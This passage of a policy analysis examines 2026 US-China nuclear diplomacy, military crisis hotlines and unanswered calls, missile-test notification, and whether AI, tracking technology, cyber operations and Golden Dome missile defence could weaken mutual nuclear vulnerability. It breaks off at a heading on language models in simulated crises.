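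In the Track 1.5 years, American participants tried to persuade their Chinese counterparts to use "strategic stability" in its narrow nuclear sense. The first Trump administration dropped the term just as the Chinese were warming to that usage. Now an American president has accepted it in a form that China can interpret in its own way. The phrase may improve the tone of relations, but it commits neither country to anything about nuclear weapons. It could also cause trouble later if Beijing treats an action such as an arms sale to Taiwan as a breach.

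In two sentences of the Shenzhen statement of 19 November, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders repeat Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 line about nuclear war and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They do not set a date or agenda, or name the officials who would take part. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

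Trump said the next day that China had agreed for the first time to talk with the United States and Russia about reducing nuclear risks. If he meant that China had never done so before, he was wrong, because all three countries have belonged to the P5 process since 2010, as Daryl Kimball points out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Kimball also finds the Shenzhen text weaker than the P5 leaders' statement of January 2022, which included a desire to make progress on disarmament. He runs the association, which campaigns for arms control, and would prefer a freeze on the size of all five arsenals, but his comparison of the two texts is accurate.

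Still, the three leaders had never met together before Shenzhen, and China had avoided three-way nuclear talks for years. The Track 1.5 participants failed because their own government ignored their advice. A dialogue that Xi has personally endorsed might avoid that problem.

Little has followed so far. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said on 25 November that the three foreign ministries would keep working on the questions the leaders had discussed and might return to nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026). "Might" is weaker than the declaration's "will". No date for the dialogue had become public by early December.

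| Contact in 2026 | What the governments publicly agreed | What is only proposed, reported or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet talks on alleged testing | Nothing | An American request that China answer the accusation |
| Visits to nuclear sites | Nothing | CNN's report, which Chinese officials dispute |
| P5 meeting in October | Nothing | A Western proposal for talks on monitoring tests |
| Washington summit in September | To build a relationship of "strategic stability" | A military memorandum on crisis communication |
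| Shenzhen summit in November | That a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought | A three-way dialogue on nuclear risks |

### Forces, doctrine, encounters and channels

By the first yardstick, the size and readiness of forces, relations have clearly worsened, and none of the talks limited any weapons. China began digging its silo fields only after the Track 1.5 meetings had lapsed, but this is weak evidence that the talks had restrained it. If Zhang's dates are right, China settled the scale of the new force while the group was still meeting regularly, with Chinese officers present. The warmer mood of 2026 did not bring visible restraint either. In July, two months after the Beijing summit, China tested a missile over the Pacific for only the third time, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The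 earlier tests were in the 1980s and in 2024.

China's declared no-first-use policy has proved more durable. Chinese participants told the Americans about a wide-ranging debate in Beijing over whether the pledge could survive if conventional strikes were destroying China's nuclear forces. China kept the pledge, but some participants still doubted that it would hold in that situation, and some asked whether it applied to Taiwan, since China regards the island as its own territory.

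The talks probably did little to keep the pledge in place. American delegates called it a good policy for China but repeatedly told the Chinese that Washington gave it little weight, which gave China little incentive to keep it. The Chinese had no more influence on American policy. They complained for years that low-yield American weapons might make nuclear use easier, and the Pentagon is now planning more limited options of that kind.

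The nuclear talks produced ideas about dangerous encounters but no rules for them. The exchange about satellites may have made one kind of disaster less likely, if the people who heard it passed it on. In September, the two armed forces had not yet concluded a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, but agreed to do so "as soon as possible".

The expert dialogue survived a decade of quarrels over Taiwan before it failed, while the official dialogue ended after a single meeting. More channels are open in 2026 than in 2020, but leaders who want a good relationship have opened most of the new ones. Sun attributes the present caution mainly to economics, with nuclear deterrence in the background, because each country has learned how much harm the other can do by withholding rare earths or advanced chips. If he is right, the calm and the talks may both come from fear of economic damage,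 and the talks have not yet been tested without it.

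## Whether channels stay open in a crisis

Three times between 2001 and 2023, American officials called the Chinese military over a confrontation and got no answer. The two countries had ways to talk. In 1998 they set up a direct line between their presidents and signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which naval and air officers meet to discuss safety. They added a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008.

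### Who called and who answered

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles from the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its crew of 24 for eleven days. Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers personally, but his embassy could not get through to them. An assistant foreign minister, Zhou Wenzhong, met him about twelve hours after the collision. Diplomats settled the matter with a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. The maritime safety group, which existed to deal with this kind of accident, discussed it five months later. By then the Pentagon had cut back its own contacts with the Chinese military.

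In August 2022, two days after Nancy Pelosi left Taiwan, China announced that it was cancelling talks between regional commanders, annual defence policy talks and maritime safety meetings. It had just fired ballistic missiles into the waters around the island. American officials said their Chinese counterparts were not returning calls from Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Austin met the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, that November, eight days after Biden and Xi met in Bali.

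An American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, and US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin promptly asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused, later saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The two countries' top diplomats met in Munich two weeks after the shootdown, but the defence ministers took much longer to meet. Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, had been under American sanctions since 2018 and would not hold a formal meeting with Austin while the sanctions remained.

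Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts when they met in California on 15 November 2023. The contacts resumed one at a time over the following ten months.

| Episode | Channels that existed | Who sought contact | Who answered, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, April 2001 | Presidential line, embassy, maritime safety group | Ambassador Prueher | An assistant foreign minister, after about 12 hours |
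| Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | Defence telephone link, commanders' talks, maritime safety group | Austin and Milley | Wei, after three and a half months; nobody for Milley before he retired |
| Balloon, February 2023 | Defence telephone link | Austin | Nobody at first; the next full conversation between defence ministers came after 14 months |
| Restoration, November 2023 | The same channels, by agreement of the presidents | Both governments | Military chiefs spoke after five weeks, defence ministers after five months, regional commanders after ten |

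After the 2022 and 2023 breaks, the two militaries resumed talking after the presidents had met. The channels reopened because relations had improved, whereas Perkovich's argument depends on the reverse. Pelosi's visit to Taiwan doesn't explain all of the silence. In October 2023 Admiral John Aquilino, then commander of American forces in the Pacific, said he had been asking to speak to two Chinese regional commanders for two and a half years, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. His requests therefore began more than a year before her visit.

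None of these episodes led to fighting, and diplomats could reach each other in all of them. A twelve-hour delay that was tolerable while China held an aircrew on Hainan could be disastrous if missiles were hitting air bases.

China withheld contact again in late 2024, but the break was narrower than before. Its military turned down a meeting that Austin had requested and ignored a call request from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The South China Morning Post reported that officers from the two countries still held their maritime safety talks in Qingdao that November. In September, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, had spoken by video with General Wu Yanan, whose command covers the South China Sea, even though Beijing had suspended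 the arms control talks in July.

Beijing seems to have learned to punish Washington by cancelling high-profile meetings while keeping routine ones. This may be because China, according to the Pentagon's report, values working-level contact as a way to gauge American intentions and shape American behaviour. Routine meetings are better than the total silence of 2022, but the colonels and one-star admirals who attend them have no power to stop a war, and the officials who have that power don't answer calls.

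### A safeguard or a licence

American officials regard these channels as a safety measure that both countries need most when tensions are high. According to the Pentagon's report, China instead treats military contacts as "a tool to punish or reward the United States". Many Chinese strategists would accept part of that criticism and defend the practice. In their view, the danger comes from American ships and aircraft operating close to China, and a reliable hotline would encourage more of these operations by making them safer for the Americans. They sometimes compare it to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu said the way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and fighters to stay away from other countries' waters. ASPI's *China's air and maritime coercion* records that a Chinese destroyer had cut across the bow of an American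 one in the Taiwan Strait the day before.

Both readings appeared at maritime safety talks in Shanghai in April 2025. The US said the meeting was about reducing "unsafe and unprofessional" actions by Chinese forces, according to AP's *US and Chinese military officials hold talks on maritime security*. The Chinese defence ministry objected to the American presence, saying it had complained about American reconnaissance, surveys and drills around China.

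The seat-belt argument is that a working crisis line encourages riskier behavior. As a rough illustration, suppose American aircraft fly 1,000 missions near China each year and one in 10,000 ends in a collision, which makes one collision every ten years. Suppose also that a fifth of collisions lead to fighting when nobody answers the phone, and a twentieth when somebody does. A working line then reduces the expected frequency of fighting from once in 50 years to once in 200. To cancel that benefit, the Americans would have to fly four times as many missions or make each one four times as likely to end in a collision.

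An increase of that size is unlikely, so the Chinese argument is weak as a claim about accidents, but it is stronger as a claim about interests. Even an American patrol that ends without an accident may have tracked a Chinese submarine, and Chinese planners worry about such surveillance because it threatens their ability to retaliate. Beijing could reasonably conclude that a hotline lowers the risk of war but still makes China worse off.

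In this reading, China's silence could discourage American flights. If nobody in China will answer after a collision, each flight carries more political risk, and a cautious president might order fewer of them. There is little sign that this worked. The United States kept flying through the years of silence, and its complaints about Chinese interceptions are evidence of how often it flew.

A simpler explanation for slow answers is that Chinese officers may have to wait for the leadership to decide what to say before they speak to foreigners. That fits 2001, when Beijing was still establishing what had happened and may have been relying on a self-serving account from its pilots, but not 2022 or 2023, when the government announced or explained its refusal.

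If Beijing habitually ignores calls, an unanswered one reveals little about its intentions. Suppose American officials think there is a 2% chance that some Chinese military move is the start of an attack, and that Beijing would certainly ignore their calls if it were. If Beijing also ignores 90% of calls when it means no harm, an unanswered call raises their estimate only to 2.2%. If it ignores just 10% of calls when it means no harm, the same silence raises the estimate to about 17%. Silence in a crisis is therefore more dangerous when the channel normally works well. Because Beijing spent 2026 rebuilding contacts, going quiet now could alarm Washington more than it did in 2022.

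### What happened to risky intercepts

Dangerous encounters in the air are the best way to see whether restored contact changed anything. The Pentagon's 2023 report, quoted in Fox News' *White House steps up effort to repair China relations*, documented more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, said this was more than in the previous decade. One night in October 2023, a Chinese fighter came within ten feet of a B-52 bomber.

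By early January 2024, defence officials were saying that unsafe intercepts had dropped off, according to KTVZ's *China's unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off*. ASPI, an Australian research institute, notes that the Pentagon later found a reduction too. At the old rate of about one intercept every four days, officials would have expected some twelve in the seven weeks after the November summit, so they could have noticed a large drop quickly. There is no figure for the decline as firm as the 180 intercepts before it. The decline was also incomplete, since American officers were still raising unsafe flying in April 2025.

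The timing counts against the military channels having produced the improvement. When officials reported it, senior officers had spoken only once since the summit, in a video call on 21 December between General Charles Brown, Milley's successor, and General Liu Zhenli. The officers who discuss flight safety did not meet until April 2024, and the regional commanders, whose forces include those pilots, did not speak until September. Most likely Xi wanted a calmer relationship, so he reopened the channels and had the pilots told to keep their distance. If so, summit diplomacy contributed something to the improvement, but hotlines did not.

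Other explanations are possible. In October 2023 the Pentagon published photographs and videos of the intercepts, which may have embarrassed Beijing into stopping them. Li Shangfu lost his post that month in a purge of the armed forces, and officers who fear investigation may avoid taking risks. American officials also decide which intercepts count as "risky", and they had less reason to publicise borderline cases once their president was trying to improve relations.

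American flights continued, which counts against a fall in flights as an innocent explanation. A Beijing research group counted about 1,200 missions by large American reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea in 2025, more than three a day, according to Global Times' *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks* (2026). The group has an interest in portraying the United States as provocative, though it also reported that limited resources were slowing the growth of some American operations.

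China may simply have shifted its pressure elsewhere. In December 2024, according to the Pentagon's report, a Chinese coast guard ship fired water cannon at a Philippine vessel, and others were sideswiped in the same operation. Around Taiwan, China flew half as many air missions in the first half of 2026 but sent more coast guard patrols, according to the journalist Albee Zhang's *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low* (2026). The Philippines is an American treaty ally, so a collision there could draw in the United States even if no Chinese pilot flew near an American plane.

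### The hotline and the rules at sea

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which important messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline used teleprinters rather than a telephone because written messages gave each side time to translate and think, and kept leaders from speaking rashly. Operators at both ends tested the line every hour so that a message would always reach someone on duty who knew how to handle it.

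The first crisis message on the Moscow-Washington hotline came from Moscow, on the morning war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and Lyndon Johnson sent a message explaining that American aircraft were heading to the area to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. A channel could prevent this sort of misunderstanding because Johnson had no reason to lie and Soviet forces nearby could watch the planes.

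Leaders could also lie over the hotline. When Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. The Soviet Union had just killed the head of that government. A hotline doesn't make messages more credible, but even a false reply showed Carter that Moscow was still willing to communicate.

American and Chinese leaders have had comparable equipment for almost three decades, but they have not developed the same habit of answering. Defence officials generally have to request a call and wait for the other side to accept, so they cannot rely on the link for urgent warnings. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin waited about a week before speaking to Bill Clinton.

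The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 set rules for how Soviet and American ships behaved near each other. The ships had been shadowing each other and sometimes colliding, and in 1967 an American destroyer scraped against two Soviet warships in two days. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, not to aim guns or missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks, and to warn each other of dangerous exercises. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and admirals met each year to review incidents. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

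American naval officials credited the agreement with a large fall in serious incidents. The two countries signed it at the height of détente, so some of the fall might have happened anyway, but détente can't explain why the meetings continued after it collapsed. A more likely reason is that both navies followed each other all over the world, so a Soviet captain who harassed an American ship could expect the same treatment off another coast.

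The agreement failed when the two governments disagreed about whether ships had the right to be in an area. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in part of the Black Sea that the Soviet Union claimed and the United States said its ships could cross. The dispute ended in 1989, when the two governments agreed on what the law of the sea allowed.

Most American encounters with China resemble the Black Sea case. The 1998 maritime agreement provides for meetings but contains no rules of conduct. Washington and Beijing added rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015, and their officers still review them every year. The rules are not legally binding, however, and they don't settle whether American surveillance off the Chinese coast is legitimate. China has also had less to gain from reciprocal courtesy because it has had fewer ships and aircraft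 near American shores.

Beijing may have more to gain from rules for military encounters as more Chinese crews operate within reach of American fighters. According to the Pentagon's report, Chinese and Russian bombers flew together into the air defence zone off Alaska for the first time in July 2024, and the two countries' coast guards patrolled the Bering Sea together that October. The most durable military channel of the Cold War existed to administer limits that Washington and Moscow had formally accepted in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

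### Warning of missile tests

Giving advance notice of a missile launch is easier for a government than answering the phone during a dispute, because it takes only one message, sent at a time the government chooses. The notice matters because early-warning satellites detect a rocket's heat before anyone can tell where it is going. In 1995 Norway told Russia about a scientific rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, and Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase.

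China gave some notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific on 25 September 2024. The Pentagon confirmed that it had been warned and called this a step in the right direction, but Japan's government said it had received no warning. In July 2026, before launching a missile from a submarine, China told regional governments, including Australia's, to expect a test within 24 hours, according to The Straits Times' *China missile test alarms Pacific powers* (2026). It is less clear what China told Washington before that launch. Chinese tracking ships were already in position, which analysts took as a sign that Beijing had planned the test well in advance. If they are right, China could probably have given longer notice.

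A day's notice of a missile launch is not unreasonable by Cold War standards. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before long-range missile launches and to give the launch and impact areas. China made a similar agreement with Russia in 2009 but has none with the United States, so it can decide each time whether to notify Washington and how much to tell it. American officials have proposed an agreement. It would be among the easiest for Beijing to accept of the measures that might reduce the risk of a mistaken nuclear response, since China already notifies Russia and has voluntarily notified other countries.

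Advance notice of China's 2026 ballistic missile launch didn't prevent criticism from Japan, Australia and New Zealand. An Associated Press analysis carried by ABC News, *China's ballistic missile launch was a message for the US* (2026), interpreted the launch as a signal to Washington. Even when a warning doesn't prevent objections, it can show that a missile is not the start of an attack.

### The channels in late 2026

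More military channels were working in the autumn of 2026 than at any time since 2022. At a conference in Canada from 31 August to 2 September, Paparo met General Yang Zhibin, who leads the Eastern Theater Command, in person for the first time, according to U.S. Pacific Command's *Readout of Adm. Samuel J. Paparo's Meetings* (2026). That command would direct Chinese forces in a war over Taiwan, and its commander was one of the two Aquilino had tried and failed to reach. During his visit to Washington later in September, Xi called for regular military dialogue to prevent crises, according to Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026).

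A working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting on 2 and 3 November in Washington. The delegations discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). A Pentagon director for China policy and a Chinese senior colonel led the delegations. When reporters asked about a possible visit to China by the American defence secretary, a Chinese spokesperson confirmed only that the two militaries were coordinating on dialogues "at different levels", according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026).

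The maritime safety group now meets regularly. It met in Honolulu in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where officers reviewed how well both sides had followed the rules for encounters and set the agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

Both November meetings took place while Chinese forces were unusually active in the western Pacific. Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, thinks the activity was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise. An American commander would have wanted to ask which it was. It is mildly encouraging that the meetings went ahead, but neither government was treating the surge as a crisis, and Beijing was not trying to punish Washington over any dispute at the time.

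The memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries promised in September could address the problem of unanswered calls. Neither government reported after the November working group that they had concluded it. More telephone lines would add little, since the equipment worked in 2022 and 2023 and Chinese officials chose not to use it. A promise to answer within a fixed number of hours, whatever the dispute, would be new. China could still break that promise, but it would then have to explain the breach as well as its original grievance.

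## Whether AI and other new technologies weaken mutual vulnerability

A promise to answer the phone within a few hours is of little use to leaders who have only minutes to decide whether to launch. New technology could shorten their time further. It could also undermine the assumption that neither country can escape retaliation, which underlies the arguments for both dialogue and acknowledging mutual vulnerability. Perkovich wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in October 2022 that there was "no technological escape" from this condition, but that was before ChatGPT was released and more than two years before Golden Dome was announced.

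To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to complete several difficult tasks. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists among them stopping the enemy from launching on warning, destroying every missile submarine within minutes, and finding all the mobile launchers. Missile defences would then have to intercept any remaining missiles. If each of these four tasks had an independent 90% chance of success, all four would succeed only 66% of the time. But a single advance in AI might help with several tasks, so the odds could improve faster than assessing each task separately would suggest.

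### How better tracking leads to more warheads

In the earlier retaliation example, an American first strike destroyed 90% of 300 Chinese warheads, and about 19 of the survivors got past 44 interceptors. If better tracking cut the share of warheads that survived from 10% to 3%, nine would be left. The defence could fire four interceptors at each, and on average about 0.3 warheads would get past them. The chance that none would get past is about 71%.

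| Chinese warheads | Share surviving | Warheads surviving | Warheads engaged | Average number arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10% | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| 300 | 3% | 9 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 11 | 89 |

China can get back to 19 by building 1,000 warheads. If only 1% survived, it would need 3,000. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warned of arms races because building more weapons is one way to offset better reconnaissance.

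The last row shows why the larger arsenal would alarm Washington. If tracking works no better than before, about 89 warheads arrive. Chinese planners have to prepare for the 3% case, while an American president considering a first strike has to fear the 10% case. Tracking technology can therefore drive a buildup years before anyone trusts it enough to attack. Zhao finds that American scholars' debates about "nuclear primacy" (the ability to disarm an enemy's nuclear forces), along with official talk of damage limitation, have strengthened Beijing's belief that Washington is preparing to fight a nuclear war.

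### Finding trucks and submarines

Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud, and machine-learning software can search their images for missile trucks much faster than human analysts. But a truck keeps moving after a satellite finds it. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and by then a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away. If one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, the attacker needs at least 44 warheads to cover the area the launcher could have reached. At that rate, the 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed would be enough to target 40 launchers.

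Gaps in satellite coverage make mobile launchers harder to track. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) questions the argument that satellite passes every 24 minutes, combined with drones and other surveillance, would be enough to track them in real time. The attacker would also have to process the data accurately and quickly enough to guide a strike. With satellites alone, a launcher could move up to 36 kilometres between the last sighting and the explosion, and the attacker would need 144 warheads. Roads and mountains would reduce these numbers considerably, because trucks can't drive everywhere, and so would weapons that could change course in flight.

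In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald simulated the hunt for mobile launchers in much more detail. He found that tracking them by radar from space would require at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat it. Satellites have since become cheaper and AI has improved, so the cost estimate may be out of date, but Chinese crews can still hide in tunnels, jam the radars or use decoys. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) also doubted that an American space radar could track China's launchers persistently, but warned that their survival was not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large.

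Chen, a journalist at the South China Morning Post, reports that a Chinese radar satellite 35,800 kilometres up recently followed a moving oil tanker in the South China Sea, and that three such satellites might watch valuable targets around the world at all hours. The tanker was about 340 metres long, while a missile truck is roughly 20 metres long and can hide among buildings, trees and other trucks, so the test points to a greater danger for American aircraft carriers than for mobile missiles.

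In peacetime, an attacker may not need to track mobile launchers. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep these launchers in garrisons, whose locations an attacker can learn in advance. The launchers become hard to hit only after they disperse. Dispersing them early in a crisis would protect China's ability to retaliate, but American analysts might interpret the movement as preparation for a launch.

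Submarines are harder to find. AI helps most in passive sonar, where it can pick out a submarine's faint sounds from ocean noise. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies that might make submarines visible and found that only AI-assisted passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) thinks new technologies are more likely to protect these submarines than to threaten them over an extended period, given the geography and how sound behaves in the sea.

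A paper published by OpenAI describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve new missile submarines goes on its first patrol. This is a thought experiment, and faster research can't make a submarine louder. But AI has greatly sped up some kinds of research in 2026, and any forecast that covers decades has to assume a pace of research. Sanchez's argument is convincing for technologies that exist or are foreseeable, but less convincing for 2045.

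His conclusion is also less reassuring for Beijing than for Washington. American submarines carry about half of the US stockpile and can hide in two oceans. China has assigned only 72 warheads to submarines, which are noisier and have to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Pacific. But a single surviving Chinese submarine with 12 single-warhead missiles would still saturate the defence in the example, and on average 1.4 warheads would get through. The Chinese military is also building a network of sensors, from the seabed to space, to find American and allied submarines, according to *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* by Graham and Singer.

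### Conventional strikes on nuclear forces

A conventional missile that lands within a few metres of its target can jam a silo's lid or bury a tunnel entrance while killing few people.

The number of missiles required is a serious obstacle to a strike on China's silos. If the United States fired two missiles at each of China's 320 new silos, and each missile had an 80% chance of disabling its target, it would use 640 missiles and about 13 silos would survive. Kristensen and Korda assign only 150 warheads to these silos, so many may be empty, but the attacker has to hit them all unless it knows which ones are loaded. China can therefore protect its loaded silos by leaving others empty. It can also defend the fields with anti-aircraft missiles, or fire before the attack lands, since slower cruise missiles take hours to cross China.

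Firing first would break China's no-first-use pledge if the incoming missiles carried conventional warheads, and China's leaders might not know whether they did.

Recent wars give mixed evidence. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and destroyed several bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the bombers were parked in the open, and most of Russia's nuclear forces were elsewhere. Buried targets have been harder to destroy. According to Perry World House, American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to bargain away its programme have not succeeded so far. Iran had weak air defences and could not threaten nuclear retaliation, so China would be a much harder target.

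### Cyber attacks on command networks

An attacker could also try to keep the launch order from reaching the missiles. Other cyber operations might blind the sensors that detect an attack or feed commanders false information. China's command network is secret, but the size of the American one suggests how difficult such operations would be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates that the American network contains more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. An intruder has many places to start, but breaking into one system doesn't stop the others from working.

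AI models are getting better at breaking into ordinary company networks, but this is not direct evidence of whether they could break into nuclear command systems, which have human operators and are much more isolated.

A government planning a cyber attack on such a system could not rehearse it fully against the real target without risking discovery. The defender might also fix the vulnerability just before the attack without knowing anyone had found it. If the attack failed, the missiles would still work. A cyber operation could delay retaliation or add to the confusion, but a president who relied on it alone would be recklessly risking the loss of dozens of cities.

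Governments can protect themselves with separate backup channels and the "fail-safe" reviews that American and Chinese experts discussed in November. They can also use AI to find their own weaknesses. Authorising officers in advance to launch if they lose contact with the capital would be more dangerous. It would make a disabling attack less likely to work, but an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely.

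### Golden Dome

President Trump's January 2025 order called for defences against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The resulting programme, Golden Dome, currently has narrower priorities. Its head, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that it would prioritise defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise attack on a country's leaders. The Pentagon plans to link existing defences by 2028 and add new technologies by 2035.

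The most ambitious part is a layer of interceptors in orbit, which would ram missiles while their engines were still burning. At that stage a missile is easy to see and has not yet released its warheads or decoys. But the engines burn for only a few minutes, and satellites in low orbit can't stay over a missile field, so at any moment most of the interceptors would be elsewhere.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system broadly consistent with Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that $743 billion of this would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit. They could engage about ten missiles at once, as Defense One (2026) also reports, at a cost of about $74 billion per missile. Guetlein puts the cost of his programme at $185 billion over ten years and says outsiders have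 misunderstood its design. The Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on that design, so outsiders cannot check whether he has found a cheaper way to do the same thing or is building something much smaller.

By late 2026 Golden Dome had shown little that would alarm Chinese missile officers. Its first large tests concentrated on software and command systems (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Twelve contractors passed ground tests for the orbital interceptors, but flight tests will not begin until 2027. Guetlein has conceded that these interceptors may cost too much to build. In November, Lawrence reported that Senate appropriators had cut the administration's $17 billion request in a draft bill (*Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The same week, the programme's deputy director told DefenseScoop that work was continuing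 with money from the previous year (*CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

Suppose the orbital interceptors work perfectly and stop ten missiles, each with one warhead. In the original example, 20 of the 30 surviving warheads then face the ground-based defence, and about 9 arrive instead of 19. China could bring that number back to about 19 with 100 more warheads, or roughly two years of growth at its average rate since 2019. The other layers in CBO's full design would reduce the number of arriving warheads further. But the full design could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to the CBO report quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

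Other countermeasures may be cheaper than warheads. China could launch many missiles at once from one area, use engines that burn out faster, or destroy a few satellites to open a gap in the defense. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), by Sam Lair, Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein, concludes that the United States would need thousands to tens of thousands of orbital interceptors, depending on the threat, and that Russia and China could easily find ways around them.

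Pimpale expects AI to cut costs so far that the United States could afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Scaling up CBO's figures, that many could engage about 128 missiles at once, little more than a quarter of China's ICBM launchers but far more than the nine warheads that survive in the 3% case. At CBO's average of about $95 million each, the interceptors would cost $9.5 trillion. The argument depends on a huge fall in price, and the same fall would make Chinese missiles and decoys cheaper too.

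CBO considers the strategic effects of a missile defense system unclear because they depend on how capable an adversary believes it to be. Chinese planners have to think about 2035 when they order missiles today, so Beijing may build against the system Trump described even if Congress pays for a far more modest one.

### Attacks that look nuclear, and less time to judge them

These technologies can be dangerous even if they do not make a disarming strike possible, because conventional and nuclear forces may rely on the same systems, a problem known as entanglement. Suppose American forces defending Taiwan attack the radars and communication links that guide Chinese missiles toward ships. If some of those links also carry orders to nuclear units, commanders in Beijing lose contact with part of their deterrent. They then find an American intrusion in another military network, meant only to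 gather intelligence. Each operation has an ordinary explanation, but together they look like the start of a first strike. AI-aided targeting could make this worse by identifying targets faster than lawyers and commanders can check which ones also have a nuclear role.

Golden Dome could create a similar problem for Washington. The August tests explored new links between sensors and weapons. If the sensors that warn of a nuclear attack also guide interceptors, China has a military reason to attack those sensors in a conventional war, and the United States has a reason to see that attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.

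New delivery systems could leave less time to assess a warning of attack. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) examines weapons that travel partway around the Earth in a low orbit and then drop toward their target. The United States normally confirms a satellite warning with ground radar, which usually detects an ICBM's warheads about 20 minutes before they land. An orbital weapon could cut that to less than ten minutes, and its target might be unclear until two minutes before impact. But in the cases studied, the United States still has time to launch a response, so an attacker could not count on preventing one.

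AI could give leaders more time to decide by combining sensor reports in seconds. It could also leave them less time if officers act on its first answer, or if each side speeds up because it expects the other to. Haste is dangerous because real attacks are rare. A hypothetical warning system might detect 99% of attacks and raise a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm from that system is still about 99% likely to be false. In a crisis that raises the daily chance to one in 1,000, the alarm is 91% likely to be real, but a president who launched in response would still start a nuclear war by mistake about one time in eleven.

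Perry World House argues that AI affects nuclear risk mainly through how organisations use it, and that armed forces take years to absorb new technology. Slow adoption would leave time to agree on rules, but officers may also depend on old models long after better ones are available.

### Language models in simulated crises

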